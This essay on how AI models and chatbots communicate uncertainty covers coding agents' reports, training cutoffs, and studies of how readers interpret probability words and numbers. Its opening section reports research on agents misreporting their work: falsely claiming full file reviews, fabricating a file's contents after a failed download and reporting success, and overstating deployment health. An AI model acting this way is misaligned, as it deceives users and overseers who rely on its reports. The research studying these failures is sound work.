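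Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a pre-release evaluation in which models summarize a coding session with failed tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. But Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete file reviews. The most likely explanation is that a failed test leaves an error message in the log, while an unopened file leaves nothing. To notice an unopened file, the model has to compare the list of files with those it opened, and training it to be honest about visible failures may not teach it to do that.

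Some agents hide obvious failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that, when its download tool doesn't work, makes up the file's contents, saves them and reports success.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for software developers on real projects, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check applied to the previous version. Another tested a plugin's startup against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

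Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success state which version the claim applies to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. The agent could have reported that startup worked with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. Such a report still gives the agent credit for the work it did, which matters because an agent that only learns to avoid false claims could do so by reporting almost nothing.

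A second model can catch many of these errors if it has the agent's log. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those that human annotators had marked. With a procedure based on the typical errors, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share them, so the figures may differ inside companies.

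An agent can also disclose limits too readily. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that this model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. Listing what remains is honest, but the user wanted the work done. An agent that can easily run a missing test should run it, and disclose only the limits it can't remove.

### What a model can know about its own limits

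A model has no log of its training comparable to the log used to check an agent's actions. When a user asks how recent its knowledge is, the model therefore has to infer the answer from the training text or rely on what its developer has told it.

A model that infers its training cutoff from its training data is likely to guess too early a date. People go on writing about an event for years, so training data that ends in June contains much less about that May than about the May before, which makes the last few months easy to miss. The model can also be wrong about today's date, because people may use it a year after its training data ends.

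A fact may have changed since a model's training data ended. Suppose a tax rate changes about once every four years, with a 1 in 48 chance each month. Eleven months after the training data ends, the chance that the rate has changed is 1 − (47 ÷ 48)¹¹, or about 21%. Even a model that learned the old rate perfectly should then have at most 79% confidence that it is still current, however consistently it repeats the figure. A model that takes the end of its training data for today's date would put the chance of a change at zero. Developers know when the training data ends and the computer's clock gives today's date, so the software can give the model both.

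A model's beliefs about its abilities can also be out of date, because its training text was written before anyone had used it and so describes older AI systems. The model might deny that it can read an image when it can, or offer to send a reminder when the app has no such function. The same model may also have web search in one app and not in another. A current list of its tools shows what is available, but not how well the model uses them. Finding that out takes testing, and developers could tell the model the results, for example that it often miscounts objects in pictures.

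More capable models are not necessarily better at reporting their limits. Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports within either the Claude or the GPT family, even though the agents' own records showed which files they had not read. According to their paper, OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. It seems safer to let software report any limits that a log can show. Smyth and colleagues measured which files each agent had opened with a program that used no AI judgment, and a developer could have a similar program print "opened 31 of 40 files" above every review.

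No log or training method lets a model list things it has never encountered. If a regulator recalled a drug last month, a model without search can't identify that recall as missing from its information. It can still state where its information ends: "I have no information on recalls since January 2026, and a recall would mean you should stop taking this. The regulator's website lists them." This covers every recall the model has missed without naming any. An answer about the boiling point of water doesn't need such a statement, so a developer has to decide which subjects change fast enough to need one.

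## How readers understand probability words

Chatbots, like most people, often express probabilities in words such as "likely" or "unlikely". Writers and readers usually assume they mean the same thing by these words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) call this assumption an "illusion of communication" in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. The IPCC's terms are a good test of it because the panel has published the range each one stands for, such as 90–100% for "very likely".

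### Readings drift toward 50%

Budescu and colleagues showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, each containing a probability word. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, highest and most probable figure they thought the IPCC meant. One group got no help, a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word.

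Few participants in the first two groups read the words as the IPCC defines them. Only 3% of those without help gave "very likely" a range entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those with the table. For "unlikely", which means a probability below 33%, the share was 9% without help and 24% with the table. Participants also put the words in the wrong order nearly twice each on average, for instance by giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely".

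Some of the sentences were harder to follow than a chatbot's should be. To get enough low-probability sentences, the researchers changed "likely" to "unlikely" in a few, producing statements such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Anyone who lost track of the two negatives would have picked a number from the wrong end of the scale. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), written by a later co-author of Budescu's, reports that double negatives confused participants more than any other wording. But a quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%, even though the sentences using that term contained no negatives.

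Larger studies gave similar results. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers in a nationally representative American survey, published by Budescu's team in 2012, put "likely" at 54% on average and "unlikely" at 44%. Those averages are ten points apart, while the IPCC's definitions of the two words are at least 33 points apart.

For a study published in 2014, the team collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers placed the IPCC's terms closer to 50% than the authors intended. One group could consult the table of definitions, and the other saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's range:

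| Term | IPCC's range | With a separate table | With the range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |

The printed range roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms. With the separate table, readers did only slightly better than chance on "unlikely". Their answers fell within its range 37% of the time, compared with 33% for a number picked at random between 0 and 100.

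According to Fordham University, Budescu's employer, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves to mean around 70%. If a chatbot is 95% sure of an answer and calls it "very likely", a user who takes that to mean 70% will expect a 30% chance of error instead of 5%. Some users will then waste time checking the answer, and others will ignore a good one.

Even with the range printed next to the word, three in five estimates fell outside it. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some participants may have let their own opinion of the event affect their answer, although the instructions stressed that the question was not about their opinion. One IPCC author saw no need for a change, since policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the current terms. But people who misread a word don't usually know they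 have, so a lack of complaints isn't very reassuring, whether from policymakers or from a chatbot's users.

Readers' interpretations aren't always so far from the intended probability. When Wintle and colleagues used sentences from US intelligence reports, participants interpreted "likely" as 73% and "unlikely" as 29% on average. The climate sentences were long and technical, and many readers already had opinions about climate change. The size of the error evidently depends on the subject and the sentence, so a developer can't fix it by always choosing a slightly stronger word.

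### Base rates, severity and prior views

Readers adjust the meaning of a probability word to fit what they already know about an event's base rate, which is how often it usually happens. They take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because rain is more common in London.

Base rates can affect how people understand even a stated number. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment by Windschitl and Weber in which all participants learned that a traveler had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Some believed the trip was to Calcutta, and others believed it was to Honolulu. The Calcutta group tended to choose terms such as "somewhat unlikely" for the risk, while the Honolulu group tended to choose terms such as "quite unlikely". When asked later to recall the number, the Calcutta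 group remembered a higher one.

This habit is sensible when readers know the base rate. But someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug doesn't know how common its side effects are, so they have to guess how likely "a slight chance of liver damage" is.

The severity of the outcome also affects how people use and interpret probability words, though its effect is harder to predict. Patt and Schrag divided 152 science students at Boston University into forecasters and viewers. In each role, half the students considered a hurricane hitting Boston and half considered early snow flurries. The forecasters chose one of the IPCC's terms for an event with a 10% chance, and they tended to use stronger words for the hurricane. The viewers chose a probability range for an event that a forecaster had called "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They most often took the phrase to mean 1–10% for the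 hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

Patt and Schrag conclude that people expect forecasters to exaggerate the likelihood of serious dangers, so they assume the true probability is lower than the words suggest. In ordinary conversation, the exaggeration and the discounting cancel out. A fixed scale such as the IPCC's stops writers from exaggerating, but readers still discount. In Patt and Schrag's example, a hurricane with a 10% chance of causing $10 million in damage has an expected cost of $1 million, but people who discount the chance to 5% will prepare for only half of that. A chatbot that used one fixed word for each probability could make users underestimate the risk of a dangerous drug interaction in the same way.

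The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because only about 38 students answered each version and they may have thought that hurricanes reach Boston less often than early snow does. Other experiments have found that people give the same phrase a higher probability when the outcome is very bad. In one by Weber and Hilton, participants estimated what a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance" for conditions from warts to cancer. Once they knew that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell as the conditions became life-threatening. A developer should therefore expect severity to change how users read a word, but can't correct for it without knowing whether it raises or lowers their estimates.

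Prior views have a clearer effect. In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) found that people who believe more strongly in climate change give a higher probability to the same prediction about it. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political views and best estimates for the intelligence sentences, perhaps because few participants had firm opinions about those forecasts. Chatbot users often have firm opinions about what they ask. Someone who already trusts a herbal remedy will probably read "likely to help" as a higher number than a skeptic does.

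Language is another source of error, which matters for chatbots because they answer in many languages. Researchers asked psychology students in London and Jinan, China, what the IPCC's terms meant. The Chinese students' median for "likely" was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". The IPCC's Chinese translation also used a word for "unlikely" that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Numbers don't need this kind of translation, and in the 2014 study, printing the numerical range beside the word made readings more alike across languages.

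### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but leave readers with different impressions. "There is a small chance of flooding" makes people think of reasons why a flood might happen, whereas "flooding is unlikely" makes them think of reasons why it won't. Psychologists call the first kind of phrase positive and the second negative, whether the event is good or bad. The IPCC's low-probability terms are all negative.

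*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared negative and positive probability phrases in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the second, 481 UK residents saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility" in four tasks. They translated the phrase into a number and chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. They also judged whether a climate scientist who used the phrase in a discussion about warming agreed with the other scientists. Finally, they looked at a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise and picked an amount that the phrase described.

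| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the flood would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought that the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Picked a sea-level rise that no model predicted | 60% | 11% |

The probabilities can't explain these differences, since "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability. Confusion about the graph can't explain them either, because the 86% of participants who answered all three questions about it correctly picked impossible-looking amounts as often as the rest did.

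A likely reason is that people use "unlikely" to contradict each other. In earlier research that Juanchich and colleagues cite, people more often described a 30% probability as "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, and as "a chance" if someone had just estimated 10%. A reader who sees "unlikely" may therefore imagine that the writer is rejecting somebody's exaggerated claim.

The discussion among scientists may have encouraged participants to look for disagreement, so later experiments used other settings. In the fifth experiment, 802 people read an IPCC projection about warming of 3 °C and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Rewording the projection to say that warming would "likely" not reach 3 °C didn't raise the estimate, which averaged 40. The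 wording had no measurable effect on how concerned people felt. In the sixth experiment, the effect on perceived agreement shrank or disappeared when the projected change was larger than participants expected. The wording clearly changes what people attend to, but their conclusions depend on their existing beliefs.

The choice between positive and negative phrases can also affect what people do. In the 2020 experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, participants in a role-playing task took necessary precautions more often when they read positive phrases. They also trusted positive phrases more and placed less blame on whoever provided the information when a decision turned out badly. Yet they rated negative phrases as more useful for deciding, perhaps because "unlikely" sounds like a recommendation to do nothing.

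### Warning of a rare but serious harm

This is a reason for a chatbot answering the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril not to write, "It is unlikely that the combination will damage your kidneys." That sentence prompts users to think of reasons they will be fine, when they should be considering whether they are among the few who won't be. "You'll most likely be fine" has the same problem. "There is a small chance that the combination will damage your kidneys" is better because it leads users to ask what could cause the damage.

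But the better phrase is wildly inaccurate here. In the experiments, "a small probability" and "a small possibility" conveyed between 15% and 19%. The actual rate in the Japanese NSAID study was about 0.13%, so a typical reader would overestimate the risk more than a hundredfold. A stronger word is unlikely to solve the problem, since Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public put even "very unlikely" at 41% on average. For a harm this rare, the chatbot has to add a number:

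> There is a small chance of kidney damage. In one study of people taking similar drugs together, it affected about 1 in 780. The risk is higher if your kidneys are weak, so it's worth asking a pharmacist to check your last blood test.

If a chatbot uses "unlikely" with a number, the order affects how readers interpret it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues on where people place an "unlikely" event in a range of outcomes. Readers tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the end of the range for "unlikely (20% chance)", as they did for "unlikely" alone, but not for "20% chance (unlikely)". They seem to give the most weight to whichever comes first.

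"Unlikely" suits a claim that has little support and that the user can disregard. Juanchich and colleagues give the example that current climate change is unlikely to be natural. A chatbot could tell a worried user that a headache is unlikely to be a brain tumor, if nothing else suggests one.

Positive phrases can also mislead when the outcome is something people want. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other participants had given both phrases the same probability. "There's a chance this supplement will help" could therefore persuade someone to take a supplement that probably won't. If a developer told a chatbot to use positive phrases everywhere, its warnings would be more effective, but it would also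 describe doubtful cures more misleadingly. It would be better for the chatbot to use positive phrases for harms and, when a benefit is improbable, to state how many people don't get it.

### A glossary, a printed range or readers' own vocabulary

The IPCC relies on a glossary, which works only if people look at it. The US intelligence services also define their terms numerically, for example as 55–80% for "likely" and 20–45% for "unlikely". Wintle and colleagues tested ways of presenting these definitions with 924 people, who read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. The others could click a link to a table of definitions, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the word.

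Participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each word covered. Wintle and colleagues then compared each participant's range with the official one by dividing their overlap by their combined span. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 percentage points out of 19, for a score of 53%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, object that this penalizes precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood the word perfectly well, but scores only 60%. They reanalyzed the data and counted how much of each reader's range lay inside the official one:

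| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates in the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The last column comes from the original analysis. By every measure, the brackets improved understanding far more than the link or the mouse-over did.

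The main reason is that participants rarely used the other two. Only 47% of those with the link clicked it, and they did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. The group as a whole therefore consulted the table for about one sentence in eight. Readers in Budescu's 2014 study opened their table equally rarely. In the mouse-over group, 46% reported using the feature, for about one sentence in four overall, even though the instructions had pointed it out. The participants were volunteers who had signed up to hear about a research project. Someone asking a chatbot a quick question would presumably make even less effort.

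A third approach is to define the words as readers already understand them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) used Americans' estimates of what four of the IPCC's terms mean on their own. It set the boundary between neighboring terms where the second began to fit better than the first. Under the more successful of the paper's two methods, "very likely" covers 75–100%, "likely" 40–75%, "unlikely" 15–40% and "very unlikely" 0–15%.

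They then checked these ranges against British and Australian readers' estimates for sentences from an IPCC report. Between 45% and 50% of the estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's own ranges, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table. The four new ranges are only slightly wider on average (25 points, compared with 22 for the IPCC's), so width explains little of the improvement.

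The method also worked for specialists. Ho and colleagues built a vocabulary from the judgments of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. Their vocabulary matched 79% of the British analysts' judgments on average, while the official American and British vocabularies matched 53% and 56%.

However, a vocabulary that fits readers' intuitions can be too coarse for a chatbot. If "very likely" covers everything from 75% to 100%, a user can't tell an answer that needs checking from one that hardly does. The four terms include no separate word for even odds, so "likely" starts at 40% and covers some events that will probably not happen. Ho and colleagues stress that no vocabulary suits every subject, since the ranges depend on the number of terms and on what people use them for.

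Official definitions of probability words also differ. In the definitions that Ho and colleagues compared, an 85% probability is "likely" for the IPCC but "very likely" for the American and British intelligence services. A chatbot user has no way of knowing which definition the chatbot follows, if any.

In a chat, an AI system should put the numerical range beside the probability word, so that users can see what the word means without looking it up, whatever definition they have in mind. Knowing how readers interpret these words still helps in choosing one. Suppose a model is about 85% sure that a tenant's landlord must return a deposit within 30 days. Under the IPCC's definitions it would say "likely", which Americans in the 2012 survey put at 54%. "Very likely (80–90%)" is closer to readers' intuitions, and the range shows the intended meaning to anyone who would otherwise take the phrase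 to mean 70%.

When an AI system prints a numerical range beside a probability word, the range should be its own estimate for that claim, not the word's standard definition. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers of "likely [55–80%]" may think the analyst estimated this particular event's probability at 55–80%, when the analyst may have had 75–85% in mind. An intelligence service that prints standard ranges can't easily avoid this confusion, but a chatbot can by printing the narrower range it has estimated, as Budescu recommends for the IPCC when the evidence allows.

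People who write reports often resist adding numbers because they fear the numbers will look scientifically measured. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that printed figures such as "1/10" beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. The analysts objected at first but got used to it, and their manager reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments. The fear is justified for a chatbot whose estimates nobody has calibrated, since a range of 80–90% is worse than no range if the answers given that range are right only 60% of the time. It is also justified when the evidence is too weak to support any probability, as with the sleep extract, but in that case a probability word is no better than a number.

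A chatbot doesn't need many probability words. Ho and colleagues found practically no difference between what the Canadian analysts meant by "very likely" and "almost certainly", or by "likely" and "probably". If a chatbot switches between such words for variety, a user might think that the change means something. It can instead use four or five words consistently and show finer differences with the number beside them.

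## When to give a number

The chance of rain is the numerical probability most people encounter most often. American newspapers and broadcasters began publishing it in 1965, so researchers have had decades to study how the public understands it. People mostly understand the number, but many don't know what it is a percentage of.

### What the percentage refers to

A "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that at least a trace of rain falls on about three in ten days with a forecast like this one. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens to choose between that meaning and two others, that it will rain 30% of the time or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose correctly. In the European cities only between a fifth and a third did, and the most common answer was 30% of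 the time. People who read the forecast that way think rain is certain. A few respondents gave other meanings, such as that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

Across all five cities, people who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning. Dutch forecasters had published these probabilities since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam still misread them. Chatbot users probably won't learn what "80% sure" means just by seeing it often, either.

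How many people misread the forecast depends partly on the answers they can choose from. In a 1980 study of 79 people in Oregon, mostly students, only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the region reading. Most of the others confused rain at one particular spot with rain somewhere in the area. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review for weather forecasters, describes a later experiment that offered "30% of simulations predict rain" as the right answer, and the vast majority chose it. So the European figures may exaggerate the confusion, but all these researchers agree that people misunderstand the event, not the number.

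The confusion hardly affects when people take an umbrella. People who chose the correct meaning said they would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who chose the time reading and 51% for the region reading. Such confusion can matter more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, an antidepressant. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist had meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, and patients seemed less anxious once they heard it that way. Neither side had noticed the misunderstanding, because both thought the sentence was clear.

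The remedy is to say what the percentage refers to. A forecaster could explain that a 30% chance of rain means it will rain after three in ten forecasts like this one, and that the figure doesn't describe how long, where or how heavily it will rain.

A stated confidence level also needs explaining. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I'm 80% sure that you can take these two drugs together." A user could take this to mean that the combination is safe for 80% of patients, that 80% of sources agree, or that 80% of the answer is correct. If the model is calibrated, it means that about 80% of the claims it makes with this much confidence are true. The first misreading is the most harmful because the user would think the combination endangers one in five patients, when the figure only describes how likely the claim is to be true.

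The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends "90% certain" over "90% probability", because "certain" makes it clearer that the number is a judgment and not a count of cases. It also advises giving the percentage for the more likely conclusion. "I'm 20% sure that you can return the shoes" sounds like weak support for returning them, but it means that the shop will probably refuse. "I'm 80% sure that you can't return them" is clearer.

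A chatbot could also explain its percentage by saying, "When I'm this sure, I'm right about eight times in ten." A developer has to check that this is true before letting a model write it. GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident in the September audit, so the statement would have been false coming from that model. If the 80% only measures how often the model repeats its answer, the accurate explanation would be "I gave this answer eight times out of ten." Users would probably find that as easy to follow as "30% of simulations", but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

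### Do numbers lead to better decisions?

Much of the research on weather decisions uses what LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, calls a cost-loss structure. A precaution has a definite cost, and doing nothing risks a larger loss. Suppose it costs a town £2,000 to salt its roads, and ice on unsalted roads costs it £10,000. Doing nothing costs, on average, £10,000 times the probability of ice, so the town should salt whenever that probability is above 20%. The town can't decide whether to salt from a forecast low of 1°C alone, because the chance of ice could be 5% or 40%.

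LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, showed participants a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid over a series of trials, and had them choose whether to salt a town's roads or take the risk. Across the experiments in his dissertation, LeClerc found that people consistently made better decisions when forecasts included an uncertainty estimate, though the best way to express it varied with the situation. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, explains that a number such as "30% chance" helps people tell when a precaution is needed. The benefit did not depend on higher education. These were laboratory tasks with invented stakes, so they show that people can use a probability but are weaker evidence of how often they do so in everyday life.

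Numbers also let people with different needs use the same forecast. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey that asked emergency managers how probable a storm had to be before they would start preparing. About 30% said 50%, and about 35% said 70%. Any single warning would come too late for some or too early for others, whereas a probability lets each manager apply their own threshold.

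Chatbot users differ in the same way. In the earlier arithmetic, a plain answer was best above 95% confidence when a mistake was serious and above 75% when it was minor. Suppose a chatbot is 85% sure that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days. Someone who is just curious can accept that, but a tenant about to sue should check it. The chatbot usually doesn't know which of them is asking. Saying "about 85%" lets each of them decide whether to check, while a warning sends the curious user to check unnecessarily and a plain answer misleads the tenant.

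Ripberger and colleagues reviewed 327 studies of how people respond to probabilities, from weather and other fields. Two researchers scored each study from 1 to 3 on whether its results would generalize, whether its design could show cause and effect, and how relevant it was to weather. These are some of the main recommendations, with what the review reports about the evidence:

| Recommendation to forecasters | Evidence |
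|---|---|
| Give a probability instead of a flat prediction | Very strong and consistent, from studies with especially high scores |
| Put a number beside any probability word | Strong, although studies of probability words generally scored low |
| Say what the probability refers to | Several studies find misreadings, and one finds that an explanation reduces them |
| Prefer percentages to fractions | No consistent advantage for either |
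| Write "1 in 5" and not "20 in 100" | Some studies find that the "1 in" form makes a risk seem larger |
| Choose deliberately between "90% chance of sun" and "10% chance of drizzle" | The effects vary with the context |

The first two rows are safe to rely on. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, the journal article that followed in 2022, stresses the same conclusion, that ordinary people can use well-presented probabilities and generally make better decisions with them. The advice on fractions is stated more firmly than the evidence supports. Ripberger and colleagues call the step from findings to recommendations the most subjective part of their work, and a chatbot developer has no strong reason to follow weather forecasters on fractions.

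The finding about flat predictions applies only to forecasts that give a probability. General remarks that nobody can ever be sure what will happen can reduce trust in a forecast.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many experts fear that the public will trust them less if they admit to any uncertainty at all. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence admitting that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

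| | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either rating, while the sentence lowered the number's rating by a full point. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, they did find that a range slightly reduced trust in the number, but the sentence reduced it more than three times as much. Trust in the source fell slightly with the sentence and hardly at all with the range. The pattern also held for migration, which divides British opinion, and people's views on migration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

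The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a live article answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain but had no measurable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The only other version that suggested uncertainty called the rate "an estimated 3.9%", so the field experiment did not test the kind of sentence that had reduced trust in the earlier online experiments. The readers had also chosen to take part, and they already trusted the statisticians.

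A larger study gave similar results outside Britain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence that said the number was uncertain without giving a range lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence lowered trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points. In a British follow-up, a range did not measurably lower trust, even when the number was a forecast of deaths in the coming week.

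Not every study agrees. In one cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. That study asked about scientists in general, whereas the British follow-up asked about the people behind one figure, which may explain the difference. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe studies in which ranges signaled honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants but dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* (2022) cites evidence that giving a health risk as a range can reduce understanding and make the source less credible. The experiments on unemployment and tigers did not cover anything so personal, which is a gap for chatbots because people ask them about their own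 health.

Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, but for a chatbot that people use every day, it is at least as important what happens after the source turns out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first received an uncertain message.

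Openness may also increase trust among people who start out doubtful. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared a persuasive text about COVID-19 vaccines with a balanced one that included side effects and uncertainties. Readers trusted the two about equally on average, but those with negative views of the vaccines trusted the balanced text more. In a second experiment, on nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more overall, though the persuasive text left them more in favor of nuclear power. The balanced texts differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, so the added trust can't be attributed to the admission of uncertainty alone.

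Some loss of trust is appropriate. A reader who learns that 17% could be anything from 10% to 34% should rely on the 17% less. Readers who are told only that "it could be somewhat higher or lower" can't tell how much less to rely on it, and they apparently assume they should rely on it much less. A chatbot that says "I might be wrong about this" leaves its users with the same problem. The sources in these experiments were officials, scientists and statisticians, so the effect may be larger or smaller for chatbots. But a developer who worries about losing users' trust has more reason to avoid vague admissions of uncertainty than numerical ranges.

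### Why speakers still prefer words

Even professional forecasters often avoid numbers. Greek officials told Gigerenzer and colleagues that meteorologists there rarely used numerical probabilities because they disagreed about what the numbers meant and how to derive them. In Italy, journalists turned the meteorologists' percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". According to Fundel and colleagues, the German weather service's early storm warnings to emergency managers still used only phrases such as "likely" and "may" in 2019.

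*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 review, points out that statements of uncertainty also hint at the speaker's attitude and intentions. Probability words can do this better than bare numbers. "There's a chance you'll be fine" comforts, and "you may not be fine" warns, even if both mean 50%. A doctor may want that effect, but a chatbot that uses such phrases pushes the user in one direction without showing them the probability.

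Vague words also protect the speaker. Nobody can show that "it might rain" was wrong, but anyone can check a forecaster's percentages against the weather once there are enough of them. Developers have the same incentive to prefer vague words, because outside testers can score a chatbot's answers when it writes "80%". Being able to check those answers is a good reason for users to want numbers.

Users don't always ask for numbers. Fundel and colleagues gave probabilities even to professionals who had said they preferred a single forecast, because they wanted to inform users' decisions rather than make them. An American general quoted by LeClerc told a meeting of atmospheric scientists that his engineers needed "less data and more decision-level information." That is a reasonable request, and a chatbot can meet it by giving advice along with the number: "I'm about 85% sure, so check before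 you sue." The user then sees the estimate behind the advice and can disagree with the advice.

### Single figures, ranges and rounding

The best-known objection to giving numbers is that they suggest more precision than anyone has. That is true of "83.7% sure". Suppose a developer has checked 100 answers that a model gave at about this level of confidence, and 84 were right. The usual margin of error puts the true rate between about 77% and 91%, so the decimal is meaningless. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 20,000 checked answers. About 200 are enough to estimate it to within five points, which supports "about 80%" but nothing more precise.

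Rounding a probability makes the reader's estimate only slightly less accurate. If a claim has an 84% chance of being true and the reader believes 80%, the expected Brier score rises by (0.84 − 0.80)² = 0.0016. If the chatbot instead writes "likely" and the reader takes that to mean 54%, the average among Americans in the 2012 survey, the score rises by (0.84 − 0.54)² = 0.09, about 56 times as much. Replacing a number with a word to avoid false precision can therefore make the reader's estimate much worse, and it hides the imprecision instead of removing it.

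Rounding fails near 0% and 100%. A 0.13% rate of kidney injury rounds to zero, and 99.6% rounds to 100%, which implies more certainty than is justified. A chatbot should write "more than 99%" or give a frequency in such cases.

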